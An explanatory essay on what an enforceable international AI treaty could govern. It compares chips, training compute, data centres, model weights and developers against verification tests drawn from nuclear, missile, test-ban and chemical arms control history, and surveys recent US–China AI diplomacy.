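# What an Enforceable International AI Treaty Would Have to Govern: Chips, Training Compute, Data Centres, Model Weights or Developers

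## What it means for a treaty to govern an object

In an international AI treaty, states promise one another to limit how they, and the companies under their laws, build or use artificial intelligence. The usual goal is to keep anyone from building a system that could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Governments can write that goal into a treaty, but inspectors cannot check it, because danger is a judgement about what a system might do, and nobody can yet settle that by examining the system's inner workings. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that many properties of the most advanced AI models are hard to verify directly even for their own developers, and that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak to verify them reliably to another party.

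Treaty drafters need a stand-in for the treaty's goal that inspectors can count, locate or watch, and that tracks the goal closely enough to be worth regulating. This stand-in is the regulatory object, the thing a rule refers to and an inspector checks. For AI, the main candidates are chips, the computation used to train a model, data centres, the finished model's weights, and developers.

### Object, goal, threshold and duty

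A road speed limit has the same structure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example that "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. The goal is safe driving, the object is a moving car, the threshold is 55 miles per hour, and the duty is not to exceed it.

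| Rule | Goal | Object | Threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Safe driving | A moving car | 55 miles per hour | Stay below it |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No nuclear attack from space | Objects carrying nuclear weapons | "In orbit", meaning at least one full circuit of the Earth | Do not place them there |
| An imagined AI rule | No AI beyond human control | A training run | A set number of arithmetic operations | Do not start without telling an inspector |

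These parts can change separately. States that have agreed to watch training runs can raise or lower the threshold number of operations at a later meeting, or replace a duty to report with a ban. Changing the object is harder, because inspectors would need different instruments and access to different places.

The object a treaty governs never matches the treaty's goal exactly. A rule can be over-inclusive, covering harmless conduct, or under-inclusive, missing harmful conduct. Under-inclusive rules are the bigger problem in a treaty between rivals, because each side has lawyers and engineers looking for gaps. The Soviet Union found one in the Outer Space Treaty soon after signing it. Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System was designed to send a missile onto an orbital path and bring it down on its target before it completed one circuit. The weapon was never "in orbit" in the treaty's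 sense, yet it could reach the United States from space and evade American early-warning radars. The United States extended its warning systems to cover the new path, and the two countries agreed on a tighter ban in 1979.

New technology can fall outside a legal definition without anyone planning it. In 1992 the US Congress placed royalties on "digital audio recording devices", expecting that every home would soon have a digital tape recorder. The definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied its music from a hard drive, a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the device, and conceded that this would make the law largely ineffective. An AI treaty runs the same risk if its drafters define the object by current hardware or training methods.

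### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least about as capable as the best in existence. Each object a treaty might govern enters the model's production at a different step.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the speed of an H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits).

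The chips then go into a data centre, a building or site that houses computers with their power supply and cooling. Fast cables link thousands of chips so they can work on one problem. A cloud company often owns the building and rents out the machines, so the owner and the user may be different firms in different countries.

The user that matters here is the developer, meaning the company, laboratory or state body that trains the model. Its engineers gather data, write the training program and start a training run. The model begins as a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The program shows the model a piece of text and has it predict what comes next. It then measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. After a very large number of these steps, the weights hold what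 the model has learned.

Each step of training requires arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the total for a run is its training compute. A developer that runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days. A limit on the number of chips in one place therefore slows a large run without preventing it, while a limit on training compute prevents it only if somebody can add up the operations. According to the UN board, frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

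After this first, long phase, called pre-training, most developers adjust the weights again in post-training. They use selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Anyone with the weights, chips and skill can do more post-training, even years later.

Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware, and they can be copied like any other files. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Inference also needs chips, often the same ones used for training, so an inspector cannot tell just from counting the chips in a data centre whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

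The first objects in this sequence are heavy, expensive and few in number, while the last fits on a storage drive.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking whether a party does what it has promised, by means that other parties trust. Gaining that trust is most of the difficulty, because a government may know exactly what its own laboratories are doing and still have no way to convince a rival.

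The UN board lists several ways to verify compliance: human auditors, software records that are hard to falsify, devices built into or attached to the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers. States can also use their own satellites and intelligence services, which arms control treaties call national technical means. The board says outsiders could check some facts now or fairly soon, including the amount of computing power, how much of it goes to training or to inference, where the machines are, where training data came from, and whether a developer followed an agreed testing procedure. These facts concern inputs and conduct, and do not establish that a model is safe.

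Enforcement is what other parties can do to stop, reverse or punish a violation once they have found it. They may be able to detect a violation but not act on it, or the reverse. A satellite may show a new data centre under construction that nobody has the power to close. A state that supplies chips can halt the next shipment but may not know what the chips in the last one are computing. The board favours computing power as a place to intervene partly because inspectors can detect and measure chips and suppliers can withhold them.

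In one scheme from the board's brief, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computers confirms that the notice exists before granting access to a large number of machines. The object is the training run, the threshold is its size, the duty is to give notice, and the check takes place at the data centre, where the provider can also enforce the rule by refusing service. The board considers this technically feasible but leaves aside the politics, which determine whether it is feasible in a treaty between rivals. If a government controls both the developer and the provider, the provider's confirmation gives a foreign power no more assurance than the government's own word. Between rivals, the board says, the hardware and software would have to detect and respond to tampering, and several countries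 would have to audit them for hidden back doors.

Verification also has to be faster than breakout time, which is the time a state needs to complete a violation once it decides to break the treaty. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors need four to notice it, they will find a finished model, and it will be too late for remedies that could have stopped the run.

### The minimum viable set

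Monitoring any object on the list takes money, staff and instruments, and some of the instruments do not exist yet. The UN board reports that expert estimates for developing verification devices built into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Each object added to a treaty also gives the other side another view into a military or commercial programme. Even basic facts, such as a computing site's location or capacity, can reveal other things that a state wants to hide. The board calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff.

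A treaty that governs more objects also requires more negotiation. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, assumes that international cooperation is complex and resource-intensive and that many AI issues do not need it. It compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international rules in several, including the oversight of companies that provide computing power, model evaluations and the monitoring of incidents. It finds lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips. This does not count against chips as a treaty's object, because the paper assesses which issues states have reason to handle jointly, on grounds such as cross-border harm and the interoperability of their rules, rather than how to catch a state that cheats.

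A treaty that governs too few objects can be evaded. A treaty might, for example, have only one rule, that training runs above a certain size need permission. If inspectors watch only declared data centres, a government can train its model in an undeclared one. Counting chips as they leave the factory would expose this if enough chips were missing to notice. A developer could also rent machines in a country outside the treaty, which the UN board names as a known way around checks that depend on where the hardware is. And a state could steal another's finished weights, gaining the capability the rule was meant to control without breaking the rule, because it has trained nothing.

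The minimum viable set is the smallest set of regulatory objects under which any state that breaks the treaty's rule runs a high risk of being caught in time for others to act. To find it, a drafter lists the ways a state could break the rule, then removes objects from the treaty until removing another would let a state use one of those ways without that risk. The set depends on the rule. A treaty that only requires notice of large training runs can govern fewer objects than one that bans them, and a treaty that restricts who may hold a capable model has to address theft.

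### Where diplomacy stands

The two states whose agreement matters most, the United States and China, have begun to talk. Their last official AI dialogue was in May 2024, and they decided to start a new one during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). After President Xi's return visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House calls the wider talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording. Beijing's account agrees on the substance, describing a dialogue on risks and benefits with a round in November, and a channel for incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

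The announcement left the channel largely undefined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, before the leaders met again, that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed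 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of what they agreed differ. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it records no new agreement on AI. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent described a narrower agreement between the two leaders that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve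 humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to come, according to AiF's Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, Trump told reporters less definitely that China would have some form of representation there, according to *Τραμπ*, from the Greek outlet myportal.gr.

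None of these statements specifies an object that an inspector could check. "Under human control" is a goal. The incident channel comes closer because it implies a duty to notify, but the other side may learn of an incident only if the government involved chooses to report it. An outsider also has nothing to count when checking a human's part in a military decision. Washington does specify objects when it acts alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

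## What makes an object verifiable and enforceable

A drafter choosing between chips, training runs, data centres, weights and developers needs to judge them all by the same requirements. The seven most important determine whether a rule about an object covers the violation, whether outsiders can check compliance, and whether they can act on what they find.

| Test | Requirement | Example from outside AI |
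|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Nobody can commit the violation without the object. | A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. |
| Distinguishability | An observer can tell forbidden use from permitted use. | A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. |
| Countability | Both sides get the same number when they count the object. | Two navies counting the battleships in a harbour will agree. |
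| Detectability | Other states can find the object without its owner's help. | Satellites can photograph a fixed missile silo. |
| Tolerable intrusion | Inspectors can check the object without learning secrets that endanger its owner. | A sensor at a factory gate can show whether a missile is of a banned type and nothing else about it. |
| Durability | The rule still catches the same conduct after the technology changes. | Bomb designs have changed since 1945, but they still need uranium or plutonium. |
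| Leverage | Other states can withhold the object, take it away or switch it off. | A foreign supplier can stop sending fuel to a power reactor. |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's case for governing computing power overlaps with this list. The board argues that computing power can be detected and measured, that chips can be withheld, that AI development needs computing power, and that few companies have large amounts of it. It treats intrusion separately, as an obstacle, and does not list distinguishability or durability.

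Many objects pass some tests and fail others. After the First World War the great powers discussed limits on armies, but soldiers were hard to count. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites British officials who regarded every German man of military age as a potential soldier. Technical knowledge is necessary for almost any weapon, but it fails the leverage test. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but kept the people who could rebuild them.

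A single shared component can make a banned object hard to distinguish from a permitted one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, whose first stages were identical. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20.

These tests measure whether a rule is feasible, not whether states want it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with chemical and nuclear weapons. Governments widely condemn chemical weapons, while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more destructive, because nuclear weapons are more valuable to the states that own them. Lamberth and Scharre add that clear rules and a small number of necessary parties also make an agreement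 more feasible.

### How much monitoring is too much

Verified arms treaties are rare. Uppsala University (2026) counts no new ones in the 2000s, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Uppsala attributes this rarity to the need for mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable.

Coe and Vaynman argue that two sides don't have to trust each other if monitoring is good enough to catch cheating. In their account, a state can always prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access, but the same access reveals other military secrets.

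Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, while the other watches it and rewards restraint with a better settlement of their disputes. In simplified form, without the model's discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The symbols stand for:

- λ, the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period
- τ, the chance that the other state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded
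- S, the value the deal creates, which a cheat would forfeit
- G, what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught and punished
- k, the cost of arming

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, in arbitrary units. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least a third of attempts. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent, monitoring must catch seven in eight. Violations therefore need much closer monitoring when they succeed quickly or change the balance of power more. Coe and Vaynman point out, for example, that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

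If satellites and spies provide the minimum monitoring needed to reassure the watching state, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If not, the watched state has to open itself up. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the monitoring needed to reassure one state stays below the level that endangers the other.

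Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is their clearest case of failure. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so convincing inspections had to include them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of such sites even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

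The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspections because shipyards built large warships in the open over several years, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on aircraft and armies did need inspections, which Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down.

In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either. The negotiators later agreed to confine the most intrusive monitoring to one production facility, where a sensor checked departing missiles for the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

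These cases show that the trade-off can block a deal and that a narrower inspection can make one possible. They do not show how often the trade-off is the main obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety and states also refuse to limit weapons they value.

In this theory, the severity of the trade-off depends on which object the treaty's drafters choose to govern. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while weapons work is smaller and quicker, and a state could disguise it as ordinary explosives testing at any of its many military bases. Both bans would prevent new bombs, but the second would require inspectors to enter far more sensitive places.

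### Technologies with many uses

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which holds that two properties largely determine how hard a civilian technology is to control. The first is distinguishability, or how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

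| | Few uses | Many military or civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites can check limits | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: no arms control agreements |

Many governments accept nuclear inspections because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries. Biotechnology is harder to inspect. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents and may be in a building that also contains valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, which Daley blames partly on ordinary political disputes.

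Durability needs its own test because a technology can move from one cell of the table to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spaceflight and for its missile force. The two became easy to tell apart later, when it put missiles in silos. With satellites, peaceful and hostile uses became harder to tell apart. By the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage one, and repeated talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

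AI software falls into the hardest category to verify because the signs of a military purpose may lie deep in the code and the same methods have uses almost everywhere. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) concludes that the arms control practice of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI at all. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says the real competition is over inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy.

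That objection is strong against a treaty that governs "AI", but weaker against one that governs a physical input, since inspectors can count machines even when they cannot judge software. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and scarce chips, but one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the military.

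A drafter can also remove the need to tell uses apart by restricting all of them. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s could have made mechanised armies easier to police by banning every motor vehicle, but this would have meant giving up civilian cars and lorries. A rule that covers all training runs above a certain size also avoids having to tell uses apart, but it restricts civilian runs too.

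### When better monitoring exposes more

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control, because a state that can see more from outside needs fewer inspectors inside. Daley thinks this is only half true for AI. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal other information in the same data, and a government has to consider what a rival might later infer from stored records with better software.

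His reference case for this is an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Neither country may carry out a training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers unless the run is declared in advance and monitored. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach.

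Even a series of brief reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and data on outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, this information might indicate when the next model is due or how fast the state could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

Daley expects a feedback loop in which a state that fears exposure shares less, leaving its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which raise the fear of exposure again. Technical evidence cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow disagreed even on how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed each year.

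Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment itself should separate the relevant fact (whether a run exceeded the limit) from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did something similar for missiles. For AI, Daley cites a method for measuring and reducing such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he says the idea that filtering would work for frontier computing against a hostile state is still conjecture. The feedback loop is also a prediction, because no such agreement exists to test it.

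The reference case assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. Daley concedes that a state that expects a lasting, decisive lead would have no reason to join.

### Covering every route to a violation

An object can pass all seven tests and still leave a treaty open to evasion if inspectors watch only some of it. For coverage to be sufficient, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) requires that any capacity large enough to break the agreement be under control. The paper defines this capacity as AI chips that together exceed a compute threshold, and it divides the task of controlling them into three problems.

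| Problem | What success requires |
|---|---|
| Escape from monitoring | No monitored site breaks the agreement. |
| Uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips that could contribute to a violation go to monitored sites. |
| Hidden capacity | Inspectors find all existing chips that could break the agreement and bring them under monitoring. |

The solutions depend on one another. The search for hidden capacity can eventually end only if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onwards, so that the hidden capacity is a fixed stock left over from before the treaty.

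Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden capacity is the problem most likely to defeat a treaty as the computing power needed for a violation falls. The other two problems, escape and acquisition, have a last resort. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Neither measure works on a site that nobody has found, and smaller sites are harder to find. Yet the eight proposals they reviewed focus on preventing escape and give less attention to acquisition and hidden sites.

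The analysis covers technical feasibility but not consumer graphics chips, legal barriers or how rival states would check each other's enforcement. It also considers only hardware, so a treaty that addresses stolen weights would need a further condition.

### Catching a violation in time

Koopmanschap and Barten stop at the moment of detection. To stop a violation, other states also have to act before it is complete:

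detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days, inspectors visit once a quarter and other states need 60 days to respond. If a government starts the run the day after a visit, inspectors won't return for about 90 days, and the response will take effect around day 150, two months after the model is finished. If the run starts at a random time, detection takes 45 days on average, so the response takes effect on day 105 on average, which is still too late. Monthly visits reduce the worst case to 90 days, which is just too late. Fortnightly visits reduce it to 74 days, provided inspectors recognise the run on their first visit.

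The cheating state can also shorten breakout time by using more chips. With twice as many, the same run might take 45 days, and a 60-day response would be too late even if inspectors noticed the run on its first day. A treaty that relies on stopping runs therefore needs a fast response as well as frequent checks.

Daley makes the same point about models that inspectors discover only after training, when someone may already have copied them. He recommends monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or a loss of market access. Late detection can still deter a state that would lose more from the penalty than it would gain from the model, but it is unlikely to deter one that expects the model to give it a lasting advantage.

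Using several detection methods makes a hidden site more likely to be found. If each of k independent checks has a probability p of finding the site, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. Four such checks that each succeed half the time would all miss the site about 6 per cent of the time.

In practice, the same feature of a site can defeat several checks at once, so the checks are not independent. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images, aerial photographs and electricity records all become less useful as a site gets smaller. Suppose hidden sites are split evenly between large and small, and each check finds 90 per cent of the large ones and 10 per cent of the small ones. Each check still finds half of all sites on average, but four checks together miss about 33 per cent of them, instead of the 6 per cent they would miss if they were independent. A government that knows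 this will build small sites, and the four checks together will miss each one about 66 per cent of the time.

Adding a check that fails for different reasons would help more than adding a fifth kind of photograph. Informants are only a partial answer, since a small site employs fewer people who might talk. Factory records do not depend on the size of the site. If they show that 5,000 chips left the plant and inspectors can find only 4,000, then 1,000 are unaccounted for, whether they are in one building or fifty.

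## What arms control treaties chose to count

Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts of uranium and plutonium for more than half a century, much as inspectors under an AI treaty might keep accounts of chips. Other treaties have counted missiles, explosions or chemicals. Each choice of what to count made some violations easy to find but left others undetected.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares the monitoring behind three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on testing. For each kind, the strongest widely used monitoring system has no known major failure, while some weaker predecessors missed serious violations. Baker cautions that well-kept state secrets would not appear in the public record.

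### A material: uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids all other members to acquire nuclear weapons. They may run reactors but must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspections focus on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both materials are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

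Centrifuges are hard to sort by purpose, because an operator can rearrange those that make reactor fuel to make bomb material. The IAEA therefore audits quantities of nuclear material. Each state reports how much it holds and where, and inspectors check whether any is missing.

An audit of this kind needs a standard for how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". The audit also needs a deadline for noticing a diversion. The IAEA's 2001 glossary bases its goals for this on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

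| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for noticing a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

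These goals apply where the IAEA has not yet concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. Under them, inspectors aim to notice missing plutonium metal within a month, while a state could make it into bomb parts in ten days. However, the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Baker also reports that some critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity.

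Inspectors don't measure every container. They choose a random sample large enough to give a set chance of catching a diversion, which the 2001 glossary puts at 90 per cent for a "high" level of assurance and 20 per cent for a "low" one. The approximate sample size is

n = N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)]

where N is the number of containers, P is the desired chance of detection and d is the number of containers a state would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty eight of them. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty can must open about 100, while a 20 per cent chance takes only 11.

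The state could instead remove 20 grams from each of the 400 cans. No can would be empty, so inspectors would have to take precise measurements, though a small sample of cans would be enough. The IAEA combines rough checks of many containers with precise checks of a few. Plants that process powders and liquids are harder to audit, because a state can hide a diversion within the ordinary discrepancies between recorded and measured amounts.

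According to Baker, in about 50 years no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. This may show that the audits deter diversion, but states that wanted a bomb could instead build undeclared facilities.

### The sites nobody declared

Iraq took that option and came close to building a bomb while under comprehensive safeguards, partly by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far it had got only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that these safeguards did not detect.

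The agreements required states to declare all their nuclear material but gave inspectors little power to look for material that a state had left out. Baker collects several explanations for this gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle on their own, considered wide-ranging inspections politically unacceptable, and had no good method for finding hidden sites.

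After Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as swabbing surfaces for stray nuclear particles. It also drafted the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice and may ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country.

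The protocol has no known major failure, but it has rarely been tested. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret fuel plant while under it. But Iran carried out undeclared nuclear work during the years it applied the protocol, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites. Finding a suspect site still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. At the end of 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

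The original omission was slow to correct because each state had to accept the protocol separately, and many had not done so when Baker wrote. A treaty that initially covers only declared sites may therefore be hard to extend to undeclared ones, unless its inspectors have the authority to visit them from the start.

### A delivery system: missiles

The SALT I agreements of 1972, the first to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles, did not provide for inspections because the Soviet Union feared espionage and rejected them. The two sides had to rely on satellites, so they limited launchers that satellites could photograph, chiefly missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines.

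Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries inside its silo. By 1972 the United States was already deploying missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, and the Soviet Union soon followed. A state that replaces the single-warhead missiles in 1,000 silos with three-warhead missiles can strike 3,000 targets instead of 1,000 without adding a launcher. Both countries' arsenals grew this way, so the launcher count was accurate but no longer tracked the danger that the agreement was meant to limit.

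Later treaties counted warheads too. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. New START, which took effect in 2011, set the limits at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). START counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles, and the host could put soft covers over the warheads to hide their design.

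Both treaties also required each side to report what it kept at every base. Baker points out that such detail makes lying riskier. A visit to one base can expose a false figure for that base, while a rival would have to know about many bases to disprove a false national total.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This made it simpler to check in one respect, because a single missile was proof of a violation. Developing a new one would also require test flights, which the other side could track by radar.

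Factories were hard to verify because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The inspectors stayed outside the buildings. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few gates in a monitored fence, where they measured, weighed or, if necessary, X-rayed it. New START's negotiators dropped gate monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

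### An event: nuclear tests

A nuclear test ban governs an event that other countries can detect without the host's cooperation. In the early 1960s, they could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from far away. Seismologists could not always tell underground explosions from earthquakes, so a ban on underground tests needed inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

In the 1963 test ban talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology, as Daley points out in War on the Rocks, and the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries moved their testing underground.

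The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors now had to measure an explosion's size as well as detect it, and experts can disagree about whether a tremor came from 140 kilotons or 160. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure yields. A companion treaty on explosions for civilian purposes, such as mining, allowed inspectors on site when an explosion would come close enough to the limit, so the most intrusive checks applied where a measurement error mattered most.

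Some AI proposals would also limit events by size. For example, a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run produces no shock wave that foreign instruments could use to measure its size.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 avoided the problem of measurement by banning every nuclear explosion. It has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it and eight had not when Baker wrote. Its sensor network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Even if the treaty took effect, an on-site inspection would need 30 votes from its 51-member executive council.

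Baker found no clear violation of any test ban. The most serious doubt is about the Vela incident of 1979, a possible explosion for which the evidence is mixed. Sensors were sparser then than now.

### A list and a purpose: chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to deal with an industry that handles poisons every day. It lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin, and carries the strictest limits. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that factories also make in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. The schedules determine what companies must declare and which sites inspectors visit.

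The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose, because chemists could get around a list alone by inventing something that was not on it. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity consistent with that use. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers chlorine when someone puts it in a bomb. Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules because water treatment and industry need so much of it. The rule also covered the Novichok nerve agents before the convention's members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019.

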